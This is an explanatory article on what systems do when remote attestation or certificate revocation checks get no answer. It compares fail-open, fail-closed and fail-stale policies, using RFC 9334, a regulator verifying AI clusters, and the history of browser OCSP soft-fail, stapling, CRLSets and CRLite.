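# Fail-open and fail-closed policies when attestation cannot be verified

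## What does it mean for verification to be unavailable?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to an outside party what hardware, firmware and software it is running. The computer measures its own software, signs the measurements with a protected key and sends them for checking. A bank might require this before its systems transact with another machine, and a cloud company might require it before adding a server to its fleet. A regulator could use it to learn what the machines in a large AI cluster are running.

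Attestation depends on services and networks that sometimes fail, so someone has to decide in advance what happens when a machine cannot be checked. Under a fail-open policy the machine proceeds as if it had passed, and under a fail-closed policy it is kept out or stops. For accidental outages, choosing between the policies means weighing downtime against risk. A regulator's default also has to work when someone causes an outage on purpose. An operator whose machines would fail the check gains from an outage under a fail-open policy, and a rival who wants those machines off gains from one under a fail-closed policy.

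### One server, one check

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published as RFC 9334. For example, when a server powers on, code in its read-only memory runs first and measures the bootloader, typically by computing a short fingerprint of the bootloader's code. The bootloader then measures the operating system kernel. A protected part of the machine, often a security chip, signs the measurements. The signed measurements are called evidence, and the server is called the attester.

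The evidence goes to a verifier, which must check that the signature comes from genuine hardware. This requires the manufacturer's certificate and data showing whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The verifier must also compare the measurements with reference values, which are fingerprints of firmware and software known to be good. The certificates, revocation data and reference values are together called collateral. The verifier then signs an attestation result, and a relying party acts on it. The relying party might be a network switch that admits the server, or a service that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model.

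Under RFC 9334, the verifier's owner decides what counts as good evidence, while the relying party's owner decides what to do with a result and therefore also what to do when there is none. A regulator that runs the verifier but leaves the switch to the cluster's operator also lets the operator decide what happens during an outage.

Attestation messages can follow two patterns. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to any relying party, even while the verifier is down. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the reply, so the verifier must be working when the relying party makes its decision.

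A passport stays good only while it is fresh. Birkholz and colleagues test freshness by subtracting the time at which the verifier generated the result from the time of the operation, and the difference must be below a threshold. The verifier can also write an expiry time into the result. Suppose it issues a result at 09:00 with a lifetime of eight hours and crashes at 09:05. A relying party that accepts the passport has no reason to notice the crash until 17:00, while one that requires a new background check for every operation notices at its next operation.

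Comparing timestamps requires clocks that both sides trust, and some protected environments don't have one. The checking party can instead send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the machine must sign and return. This works without a shared clock but requires a live exchange. Alternatively, a distributor can periodically broadcast a marker, called an epoch ID, for everyone to include in their messages, but this adds another service that can fail. An attacker who blocks the markers from reaching one machine can leave its evidence permanently stale, which Birkholz and colleagues classify as a denial of service.

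### Pass, fail and no answer

An attestation check can fail because the evidence does not satisfy the verifier or because the result does not satisfy the relying party. RFC 9334 also lists the case in which the verifier is "unreachable or unavailable". A check can therefore pass, fail or produce no result. A missing result provides no information about the machine's software, but it may provide some about the people around the machine if they had a motive to prevent the check.

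*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the IETF, gives the third outcome its own codes. It defines eight claims that a verifier can make about a machine, covering things such as its hardware, its configuration and the programs in its memory. Each claim takes a whole number from −128 to 127. The standard codes from 2 to 31 affirm that the machine is trustworthy in that respect, those from 32 to 95 warn, and those from 96 to 127 mean the verifier found it untrustworthy. For example, evidence that fails its cryptographic check gets 99. Most of the negative numbers repeat these tiers for non-standard reasons.

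Three values sit outside all of this, in a tier whose name is "None":

| Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The evidence is not sufficient for a conclusion |
| 1 | The evidence contains elements that the verifier cannot evaluate |
| −1 | The verifier malfunctioned during the appraisal |

An answer can also be incomplete, because each claim has its own number. For example, a verifier might affirm a server's hardware but have nothing to report about its programs.

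The encoding does not cover every outage. A verifier can send −1 only if it still works well enough to sign a message. When it is fully down, the relying party gets nothing and has to infer the outage from a timeout. None of the three codes specifically means that collateral was missing, and a gap in the verifier's data could be mistaken for a problem with the server. The draft's code 97, which belongs to the untrustworthy tier, is for hardware or firmware that the verifier should recognise but does not. If a manufacturer ships new firmware before the matching reference values reach the verifier, an honest server could plausibly get that code.

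A relying party may also treat these outcomes the same way even when they are recorded separately. In the process that Voit and colleagues suggest for relying parties, a machine gets in only if every mandatory claim is in the affirming tier, so a 0 or a −1 on one of those claims keeps it out just as a 99 would. The relying party assigns the machine an empty set of claims if a signature or nonce does not match, or if too much time has passed since the verifier saw the evidence. A possible forgery therefore looks the same as an old result, and an owner who wants to react differently to the two has to log the reason separately.

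### Where the answer gets lost

The server's journey has four places where an answer can disappear, and different people control them.

| What goes wrong | Who controls it |
| --- | --- |
| The machine sends no evidence | The machine's operator |
| The network path breaks | The operator on its own premises, network companies beyond them, and any attacker who can block or flood the link |
| The verifier is down | Whoever runs it, such as a regulator, a cloud company or a chip vendor |
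| The collateral is missing | Usually the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and publishes the reference values |

The first two are hard to tell apart from outside. A regulator who receives nothing from a server does not know whether it crashed, a cable was cut, or somebody switched off the attestation software and left the rest running. A single fault can also block evidence from parts that still work. RFC 9334 describes a router with many slots, each producing its own evidence, in which only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. A server with several GPUs could have the same arrangement, so a fault in the component that communicates with the verifier would block evidence from all the others.

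A verifier outage tends to be wider, since it affects every machine that needs a new result, whoever owns it. A cluster's operator normally has no control over the verifier, though it could try to overload the verifier with requests. When collateral is missing, the verifier may be running normally but still be unable to finish the check. For example, NVIDIA runs online services that supply data for checking its GPUs, so a regulator's verifier could depend on a company that is neither the regulator nor the operator. A verifier can keep copies of collateral to use during an outage of such a service, but they will not include revocations issued after the copies were made.

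So the operator, who may have something to hide, fully controls one of the four places and part of another. The regulator fully controls at most one, and only if it runs the verifier itself.

### Open, closed and stale

Google's book on building secure and reliable systems illustrates the two basic policies with an access-control list, the file that records who may use a resource. If the file fails to load, a system built for reliability fails open, assuming "allow all" and continuing to serve requests, while a system built for security fails closed, assuming "deny all". Failing open is called "soft-fail" in web browsers, where it means accepting a certificate whose revocation status could not be checked.

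Failing stale means continuing to use the last good answer or configuration for a time. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses the term in describing the changes it made after two global outages in late 2025. A faulty update to its bot-detection system triggered the first outage. If that system now receives data it cannot read, it keeps the old configuration. If no old configuration is available, it fails open, because Cloudflare prefers serving traffic without bot detection to serving none. For other products, the company chose between failing open and failing closed case by case. A fail-stale policy must still specify whether to fail open or closed when the old answer is missing or too old.

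In attestation, failing stale is different from ordinary caching. If a result is valid for eight hours, a server can present it in the sixth hour, even during an outage. The policy becomes fail-stale only when the relying party still accepts the result in the ninth hour because it cannot get a new one.

The terms can be confusing because sources use them differently. Nokia's *Bypass modes*, a manual page for network equipment, uses "fail to closed" to mean forwarding traffic when a processing module is missing and "fail to open" to mean dropping it, the reverse of the usual sense. "Fail-safe" is even more confusing. NIST's *fail safe*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as shutting functions down in a way that prevents damage, and adds that the failure might still compromise security, whereas the best-known paper on secure design uses it to mean refusing access.

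That 1975 paper, by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, contains the classic case for failing closed. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* reprints their eight principles. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, designers start from no access and specify the conditions that permit it, instead of starting from access and listing the exceptions. The reason is that designers make mistakes. When a mechanism that grants permission contains a mistake, it tends to refuse access, and people notice quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let them through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. RFC 9334 also starts from no access, with the relying party treating a machine as non-compliant until an acceptable result arrives.

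Another of the eight principles, that every access should be checked, applies to failing stale. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update every stored result, which it cannot do during an outage.

Massacci argues that the case for refusal rests on an unstated assumption that people use computers to get information. If Alice asks for a file and the system refuses, she still has whatever she had before, so refusal is a safe state. Refusal can be unsafe when software controls equipment. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The controllers kept rebooting to re-establish the connection until the heating shut off in freezing weather. Massacci also points to a US government catalogue of security measures under which organisations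 must choose between failing open and failing closed, but which gives no guidance on how to choose.

### Admission and continued operation

An AI cluster can fall on either side of Massacci's distinction, depending on when the check takes place. RFC 9334 contains examples of both kinds. In one, which resembles the case of Alice and her file, a device asks to join a network and a switch or router decides whether to let it in. If the verifier is down and the policy is to fail closed, the device has to wait and the network goes without its contribution, but everything already connected keeps working.

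In the other, a timer in a protected part of a running device must receive regular, fresh attestation results. If they stop coming, it forces a reboot. Birkholz and colleagues include it as a defence against malware that blocks reboots to hold a whole fleet to ransom. Such a timer is a dead man's switch, a rule that treats silence beyond a set time as failure. Here failing closed interrupts work in progress, whether the silence comes from malware or from a fault at the verifier.

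A regulator could well want both kinds of check, since a clean result at admission does not show what a server is running a month later. But the two can interact badly if a verifier outage lasts until the results already issued begin to expire. As the timers go off, each server reboots, tries to rejoin the network, cannot get the fresh result it needs, and stays out until the verifier comes back, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

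## Why did browsers accept certificates they could not check?

Web browsers also have to decide what to do when a check gets no answer, and engineers have argued about this in public for years. When someone opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the connection if the signature is valid, the certificate has not expired and the site proves it holds the matching private key.

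A certificate can become unsafe long before it expires. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers steal private keys from web servers. A thief with a site's key could impersonate the site until its certificate expired, which might be years later. Site owners therefore asked their certificate authorities to revoke the old certificates. *Certificate revocation* (Mutton, 2014), an article for the internet-monitoring company Netcraft, reported more than 80,000 revocations in the first week.

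Browsers had two ways to learn about a revocation. The older one is the revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of every certificate an authority has revoked. A browser can keep the list until it goes out of date, but some lists are large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that the list for a typical certificate was 51 KB and the largest was 76 MB. The newer method is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser ask about a single certificate. The authority's server, called a responder, sends back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, and the browser can usually reuse it for several days.

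In attestation terms, the browser is both the verifier and the relying party, and the authority's answer is part of the collateral. Liu and colleagues point out that the certificate standard gives a certificate the status "undetermined" when no revocation data is available, but does not specify what a browser should do with such a certificate. That left the decision to browser makers, and most chose soft-fail.

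### The case against refusing

Revocation checks were slow and often failed. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on his blog ImperialViolet, Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, reported that the median successful OCSP check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second. *Improving Revocation* (November 2015), from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, put a successful check at about 350 milliseconds and reported that checks timed out about 15% of the time. At that rate, a browser that required an answer would refuse to load about three of every 20 sites it had to check.

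By 2015, the delay was shrinking for some users. Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, in *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, recorded about 42 million OCSP requests at the University of California at Berkeley's internet link that summer. The median lookup took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 291 in a 2012 study. They attribute the improvement to content delivery networks, which keep copies of data on servers close to users and handled 94% of the requests. Berkeley's very good connection may explain why its figure is much lower than Mozilla's from the same year.

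Soft-fail also gives browser makers a reason to spend less time waiting for a revocation response. Mozilla's *History of Revocation Checking* records that Firefox cut its timeout for soft-fail checks from ten seconds to three, but kept the ten-second limit for users who had chosen hard-fail. The shorter wait makes browsing faster, but it also means an attacker has to delay a response for only three seconds.

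Hotel networks caused a different problem. Many show a login or payment page before letting a guest onto the internet. The page often uses a secure connection, so the browser needs to check its certificate, but the network blocks the check until the guest has logged in or paid. Under hard-fail, the guest could never get online. GRC's *The case for "OCSP Must-Staple"*, from security commentator Steve Gibson's software company, reasonably argues that hotels would have let the checks through if browsers had been strict from the start. However, the networks were already in place by the time anyone proposed strictness. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* adds that a strict browser would make people on such networks click through unnecessary security warnings.

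The engineers also worried about deliberate outages. If every browser refused to connect when a responder did not answer, an attacker could take down many websites by flooding one responder with traffic. Langley argued in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that attackers would therefore target the responders, and that the certificate authorities, which pay for them, might not be able to afford the defence.

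Liu and colleagues disagreed. Revocation lists and OCSP answers can be stored and copied, so authorities can use content delivery networks to spread the load. The Berkeley data suggests that the busiest authorities were already doing this by 2015.

But large outages still happened. Chung, Lok and colleagues queried 536 responders every hour from six locations around the world between April and September 2018 (*Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*). On average, 1.7% of requests failed, and more than a third of the responders had at least one outage. On 25 April, responders belonging to the certificate authority Comodo stopped answering requests from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul for two hours, so clients there could not check certificates for almost 163,000 of the million most popular domains. Under hard-fail, browsers without a recent stored answer would have refused to open those sites. Some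 local failures lasted much longer. Until the end of August, a client in São Paulo could not get an answer about a certificate belonging to Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks.

Strict checking would also have hurt browser makers for the failures of certificate authorities. When a responder is down and a strict browser refuses to open a page, the user thinks the browser is broken, especially if a rival browser opens the same page. Liu and colleagues thought that browsers should refuse anyway, partly because angry customers would then press the authorities to run better services. But the first browser maker to do so would have lost users while it waited for those services to improve.

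### What browsers did when no answer came

In March 2011, Langley tested how browsers responded when revocation checks failed, and he described the results in *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011). He wrote a proxy, a program that sits between a browser and the internet, to let connections to secure websites through but return an error to every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari opened the sites with no sign of a problem. Firefox only removed the marking it gave to extended validation certificates, for which the authority investigates the owner more thoroughly. Chrome on Windows displayed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

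Liu and colleagues carried out a much larger test four years later. They created their own root certificate, the kind at the top of a chain of trust, and installed it in each browser so that they could issue whatever certificates they liked. A root usually signs intermediate certificates, which in turn sign the certificates of individual websites. The test suite had 244 configurations, which varied in four ways:

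- the number of intermediates, from none to three
- whether the certificates pointed to a revocation list, an OCSP responder or both
- whether the site's certificate had extended validation
- whether the revocation data was available

The tests made the data unavailable by using a nonexistent server address, a "page not found" error, a server that never replied, and a responder that answered "unknown". Each test had fresh certificates so that a browser could not rely on a stored answer. A script on a web page then tried to fetch a file from each test site, and a failed download meant that the browser had rejected the certificate. The suite ran on 30 combinations of browser and operating system, with default settings.

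No browser checked every certificate and refused whenever an answer was missing. The desktop browsers differed a lot in how they treated missing answers:

| Browser | No answer about the site's own certificate | No answer about the first intermediate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Refused | Refused |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Asked the user | Refused |
| Internet Explorer 7–9 | Accepted | Refused |
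| Safari 6–8 | Accepted | Refused if the certificate used a revocation list |
| Opera 31 | Accepted | Refused, but on Apple computers only if the certificate used a revocation list |
| Chrome 44 on Windows | Accepted | Refused if the certificate used a revocation list |
| Chrome 44 on Apple computers | Accepted | The same, but only for sites with extended validation |
| Firefox 40 and Opera 12 | Accepted | Accepted |

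The table applies to chains with at least one intermediate certificate. In chains with none, Safari and Opera 31 applied the stricter treatment to the site's own certificate. On phones, none of the browsers checked for revocation, so they accepted even certificates that the authority had revoked.

Only Internet Explorer 11 refused outright when it could not check the site's own certificate. This is uncertain, because Eric Lawrence, who worked on Internet Explorer at Microsoft, describes soft-fail as its usual behaviour in *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* on text/plain. Internet Explorer 11, Safari, Chrome and Opera 31 accepted certificates when the responder answered "unknown". Firefox rejected certificates in that case but accepted them when the responder did not answer. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the gaps in the desktop browsers came from decisions or bugs, but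 the pattern is so irregular that both probably contributed.

### Where the attacker stands

In his 2014 post, Langley argued that soft-fail checks were useless. He first explained that an attacker who wants to use a website's stolen and revoked certificate has to intercept traffic between the user and the site, since otherwise the user reaches the real server. He then considered where such an attacker could be.

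The attacker is usually near the user, for example running a fake Wi-Fi access point or working at the user's internet provider. All of the user's traffic, including the OCSP request, passes through the attacker. The attacker discards the request, and the browser gives up after a few seconds and accepts the revoked certificate because of soft-fail.

A government can also block revocation checks from further away if it controls the cables into and out of a country, because it can block any traffic that crosses them. Langley's example is Syria trying to intercept connections to Facebook.

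The hardest case for Langley's argument is an attacker near the website's server, who can intercept traffic to the site but not the user's requests to the certificate authority. The attacker might also hijack the domain by persuading a registrar to point it at a different machine. In 2011, Langley thought revocation would work here because users would get a definite "revoked" response from the authority. By 2014, he had two reasons to think otherwise.

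Langley's first reason involves stapling, in which a website fetches the authority's signed answer itself and sends it with the certificate. An attacker can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and keep presenting it until it expires, typically after several days. Langley expected the site's owners to notice and correct most hijackings before then. His other reason is that the attacker may not need the revoked certificate. Authorities usually confirm control of a domain by sending an email or looking for a particular page on the site, so an attacker who controls the site can pass that test and get a new certificate. If the owners have that one revoked, the attacker can go to another authority for the next.

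A critic had raised a similar objection on a mailing list two years earlier, suggesting that OCSP still works unless the attacker can block traffic at the user's gateway. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that a large network company could divert the OCSP traffic too. He admitted that soft-fail might help in a few odd situations, such as when a site has several network connections, the attacker sits in front of only one, and no certificate authority happens to use that connection. He thought that having to look for such examples proved his point.

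A hard-fail browser would have stopped the attacker at the Wi-Fi access point and the one who controls a country's cables, because both rely on the browser accepting a certificate when no revocation answer arrives. It would not have stopped the attacker who hijacked a site, because in that case the browser does receive an answer, either a genuine "good" that has not yet expired or one about a new certificate that nobody has revoked. Langley's argument about nearby attackers and states therefore counts only against soft-fail, while his argument about hijackers counts against hard-fail as well.

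Langley nevertheless ruled out hard-fail because it would make websites less available. The alternative was soft-fail checks, which slowed down browsing, revealed to certificate authorities which sites people were visiting, and did not stop the attackers he had in mind. In 2012 he compared them to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome stopped making the checks by default for most certificates and instead received a short list of important revocations through its update system. Microsoft's Edge team followed in 2018, and Lawrence gives similar reasons.

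Both browsers still offer companies hard-fail for certificates that trace back to a company's own private root. A company that turns it on can run its own revocation server, and is the one affected if the server goes down. The browser maker's reputation then doesn't depend on responders that belong to dozens of other organisations.

### The exception for signed software

Langley made an exception for code signing, in which a software maker signs a program so that computers can confirm where it came from. Suppose a criminal steals a software maker's signing key, signs malware with it and emails the malware to an office worker. The authority has already revoked the certificate. When the worker's computer checks the certificate, it receives the response "revoked" and can block the program.

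The computer may well use soft-fail, but the criminal would still have to intercept the worker's traffic to get past the check, and sending an email does not give them control over the worker's network. ImperialViolet concludes that online checks make sense here because they make the attack substantially harder. Windows and Apple computers made such checks in 2015, although Zhu and colleagues estimate that these checks accounted for at most 5% of the OCSP requests at Berkeley.

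The difference between the two cases suggests that, in general, a fail-open check protects only where the attacker cannot also block it. One way to apply this rule is to ask whether blocking the check requires anything beyond what the attacker needs for the attack itself. Someone running a fake access point needs nothing more, so the check does not make the attack harder, but someone sending malware by email would also need control of a network.

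For the same reason, a responder's reliability is a poor guide to how much protection a soft-fail check gives. If a check works 99% of the time and failures are random, a revoked certificate gets through one time in a hundred, but an attacker who can cause the failure can get it through at will. The same applies to attestation when a cluster's operator controls the network path between the machines and the verifier.

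### Could every attacker block the check?

Langley's critics accepted that an attacker who can block a check can defeat soft-fail, but they disagreed with him about how many attackers can do so. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* argues that not all attackers can get into a position to block the check, and that soft-fail stops those who can't. In GRC's *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Chrome's CRLSets*, Gibson accuses Langley of allowing "the perfect to be the enemy of the good".

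An attack in the summer of 2011 provides some evidence that interceptors do not always block revocation checks. Intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including some for Google's domains. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, examined the logs of the company's OCSP responder. Between 4 and 29 August, the responder received checks on a fraudulent Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Somebody was intercepting traffic on a huge scale and letting the revocation checks through.

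This gives GRC little support, because DigiNotar did not revoke the certificate until the evening of 29 August. Before then, a check would not have exposed the fraud to the user, so the interceptors had no reason to block it. We cannot tell from the logs whether they would have blocked checks that showed the certificate as revoked.

The logs did help investigators work out who had been affected, a benefit of online checks that Langley's argument leaves out. An empty log is harder to interpret. Alden (2012), in *comodo seen issuing certificates unwisely*, described a similar incident at Comodo, where he worked. After revoking fraudulent certificates for Google's sites in 2011, Comodo watched for OCSP requests about them and saw none from Iran. Alden took this as good evidence that nobody had used the certificates on the internet. He may well have been right, but an attacker who blocked every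 request would have left the same empty log. Alden agreed with the critics of soft-fail and wrote that the people handling the incident would have liked hard-fail. Without it, the browser makers had to block the certificates themselves.

Mutton found a better counterexample. Suppose a fraudster registers paypol.com, gets a certificate for it and waits for people to mistake it for PayPal. If the authority revokes the certificate, a soft-fail check is likely to work, because the fraudster doesn't control the visitors' networks. Langley's argument assumed that an attacker must intercept traffic to somebody else's site, but here the victims go directly to the attacker's site. The protection is limited, because the fraudster could staple an old "good" answer for a few days or look for another authority. Still, Langley was wrong to treat signed software as the only exception.

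GRC also thought that Langley exaggerated the cost of hard-fail. Firefox had an optional setting that made it refuse a connection when it received no OCSP answer, and GRC had used it without a problem since it became available. That is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's 15% timeout rate. The difference may be partly because Firefox waited ten seconds in this mode but only three by default, so some checks that timed out for ordinary users would have succeeded with a longer wait. One company's experience is weak evidence about hotel guests and people with bad connections, and GRC itself mentions that Windows users who chose hard-fail might get false alarms.

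The critics' other main argument was that a browser can still use a revocation list it downloaded earlier when an attacker blocks new requests. If a laptop downloads a list at home on Monday and connects to a malicious network in a café on Tuesday, it can still reject any certificate on that list. Mutton noted that browsers could keep many of these lists for up to ten days.

Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that the laptop would probably not have the right list. Software that can use OCSP prefers it because the answers are much smaller, but each answer covers only one certificate. The Windows component that many browsers relied on downloaded an authority's list only after storing 50 or more OCSP answers for certificates from the same issuer. Authorities knew this and split their lists to save bandwidth, so the part on the laptop might not cover the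 site under attack.

His reply shows that browsers in 2014 rarely benefited from stored lists, but not that stored lists are a bad idea. Langley had given the same reason for Chrome's list in 2012. An attacker can defeat an online check by blocking it only during the attack, but keeping a revocation out of a regularly updated list requires blocking every update from the moment of the revocation. Someone running a fake access point in a café cannot do this because they control a customer's connection for only an hour or two, but a government that controls the country's cables might be able to.

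## How did the web come to need fewer live checks?

An attacker on the same network as the user can block a live revocation check. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, quotes Langley's view that two alternatives might work: certificates that last only days, or a rule that websites must deliver the certificate authority's answer themselves. The web tried both, and browser makers also began sending revocations to every browser in advance.

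### Stapling and Must-Staple

In stapling, the website's server, rather than the browser, sends an OCSP request to the certificate authority and stores the signed answer. When a browser connects, the server sends that answer along with the certificate, and the browser checks the authority's signature and the answer's expiry time. The passport model in attestation works the same way. The browser no longer waits for a responder, the authority no longer learns who visits the site, and a hotel guest can check the payment page's certificate before getting online.

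Stapling can also make short outages harmless. Chung and colleagues found that OCSP answers were valid for a median of a week, while responder outages typically lasted a few hours. A server that fetches a new answer every day, and keeps the old one when a request fails, could get through an outage of about six days.

Stapling alone, though, leaves soft-fail in place. A criminal using a stolen certificate can leave out the staple, and a browser that tolerates missing answers will accept the certificate. Must-Staple, which became an internet standard in 2015, puts a marker inside the certificate, and a browser that supports it must refuse the connection unless it receives a valid staple. The criminal cannot remove the marker without breaking the authority's signature, but could still use an old "good" answer until it expired. Site owners decided whether to request the marker, so a bank could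 choose hard-fail for its own site without imposing it on others.

Few sites adopted the OCSP Must-Staple marker. In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found it in 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or roughly 0.03%. Only 100 of those belonged to the million most popular sites.

Limited browser support was one reason. Researchers set up a site with a Must-Staple certificate, turned stapling off and visited it with 16 combinations of browser and operating system. All 16 asked for a staple, but only Firefox, on desktop computers and Android, refused the connection when none came. The others accepted the certificate without sending their own OCSP request.

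Web servers were the other problem. Chung and colleagues built an OCSP responder that they could make fail on demand, then observed how two popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, handled its failures.

| Situation | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first visitor arrives | Delays the connection while it fetches an answer | Sends no staple |
| The stored answer expires | Keeps sending it | Fetches a new one |
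| The responder is down | Deletes the stored answer, even if it is still valid, and sends no staple | Keeps sending the stored answer until it expires |
| The responder returns an error | Deletes the stored answer and sends the error | Keeps sending the stored answer until it expires |

Under Must-Staple, the first visitor to an Nginx site would get an error page in Firefox. Apache's fault was worse because the server deleted valid answers that should have protected a site for days, so an hour-long responder outage could take the site down.

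Browser makers knew about these faults. In March 2016, someone asked in the Chrome mailing list thread *Feature request* (2016) why Chrome did not support Must-Staple. Ryan Sleevi, a Chrome engineer, replied that sites stapling with Apache or Nginx would send "junk" to some of their visitors. Enforcing Must-Staple would have turned that junk into failed connections. But as long as only one browser enforced it, the servers' maintainers were under little pressure to fix the faults.

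Ordinary stapling spread further, mostly where a supplier turned it on for its customers. Netcraft's *Microsoft achieves world domination in OCSP stapling* reported that in July 2013 servers sent a staple with 22% of certificates, and that 96% of those came from computers running Windows, whose web server stapled by default, while Apache and Nginx did not. Chung and colleagues found that the number of popular sites stapling with Cloudflare certificates rose from 11,675 to 78,907 in one month of 2017.

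Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically, had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 count. It stopped accepting most new requests for them in January 2025 and all requests that May. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Aas (2024) blamed the lack of browser support and said that popular web servers still implemented stapling in ways that risked serious downtime.

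### Lists stored in the browser

Chrome's short list of revocations, called a CRLSet, dates from 2012. Before that, Google responded to major incidents with software updates, which took effect only when the user restarted the browser. Langley explained on ImperialViolet that the list could take effect without a restart.

Google's servers download the revocation lists that certificate authorities publish and send Chrome a shorter list of selected entries. Chromium's *CRLSets* says this shorter list is mainly for blocking certificates quickly in an emergency, and that other revocations are secondary. Google publishes the code that reads the shorter list but not the process that generates it.

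Firefox's system, CRLite, aims to cover every revocation. The full set of published lists comes to about 300 MB, which is far too much to send to each user every day, so Mozilla compresses it. This depends on knowing which certificates exist. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency, and Mozilla can compare the logs with the revocation lists to sort certificates into revoked and good. It then builds a test with two stages:

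1. A filter matches every revoked certificate, along with a small share of good ones that match by chance.
2. For each certificate that matches, one further bit records whether it is really revoked.

Mozilla can run every known certificate through the filter beforehand to find the good ones that match by chance and correct for them. The finished test is correct for every certificate used to build it.

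Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, counted more than 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones in November 2024. If the filter wrongly matches one good certificate in 64, it needs about six bits for each revoked certificate, or 48 million bits. It would match the 8 million revoked certificates and about 14 million good ones, and the second stage needs one bit for each match, or 22 million bits. The total is 70 million bits, a little under 9 MB. Schanck reduced this to 6.7 MB by treating each issuer separately, since some issuers revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others.

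Download size had already held CRLite back for years. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed the system in *CRLite* in 2017, and Mozilla built it soon afterwards. By mid-2024 a Firefox user who turned it on had to download about 26 MB every ten days, and Mozilla never made that version the default. Ristić (2025), in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, suggests that Let's Encrypt's plan to abandon OCSP may have pushed Mozilla to finish the work. The smaller version reached all desktop users with Firefox 137 in April 2025.

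Mozilla's *CRLite* compares the two systems:

| | Chrome's CRLSets | Firefox's CRLite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revocations covered | About 35,000 of 4 million, or 1% | All those for publicly logged certificates |
| Download | About 600 kB a day | About 300 kB a day on average |
| Update interval | Daily | Every 12 hours |

These are Mozilla's figures about a competitor, and the 1% would matter less if Google reliably picked the revocations that protect users. Mozilla doubts that anyone can do this, because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason and authorities often use the reason codes ambiguously.

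CRLite also made Firefox faster. As its share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds, because Firefox was making fewer OCSP requests. Chrome had little to gain this way because it had already stopped most live checks.

A stored list may not have an answer for every certificate. In Schanck's tests, CRLite had information about 93% of the certificates that users encountered. For the rest, the lookup returns "not in universe" or "no data". Firefox could once fall back on OCSP then, but Mozilla decided to turn OCSP off, from Firefox 142, for certificates whose authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Firefox presumably accepts these certificates when CRLite has no information about them, because it has no other source to check.

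Out-of-date lists are a separate problem. The lookup that Schanck describes does not check the age of the data, and Mozilla's announcement does not mention an age limit. If Firefox has no separate limit, a laptop that last updated a month ago will still reject every certificate marked as revoked in its old list but accept any revoked since. The old list will not cover certificates issued after the last update. Firefox would therefore fail stale for the certificates its list covers and probably fail open for newer ones. Chrome, by contrast, once made a live check when a site had an extended validation certificate and no fresh CRLSet covered it, according to an older version of Chromium's documentation.

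### The end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt

Once browsers used revocation lists, certificate authorities had less reason to keep answering individual queries. Heise's *Schedule published* reported that the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree the rules for certificates, had made OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory. Let's Encrypt removed OCSP addresses from new certificates on 7 May 2025 and switched off its responders on 6 August. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so by then all those with OCSP addresses had expired and browsers no longer needed the responders.

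At its peak earlier that year, the OCSP service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for closing it. Running the responders also took considerable resources every year.

Let's Encrypt now provides revocation data only through its published lists, which can be wrong. On 3 June 2026, an internal alert showed that a database fault had temporarily left recent revocations out of the lists, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026). A browser maker that downloaded a faulty list would have had no sign that anything was missing, so even hard-fail would not have helped.

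### Short-lived certificates

A certificate that expires within days hardly needs revocation. The website's renewal software periodically proves to the certificate authority that it controls the domain, and the authority issues a new certificate. If someone steals the key, the owner switches to a new key and waits for the old certificate to expire.

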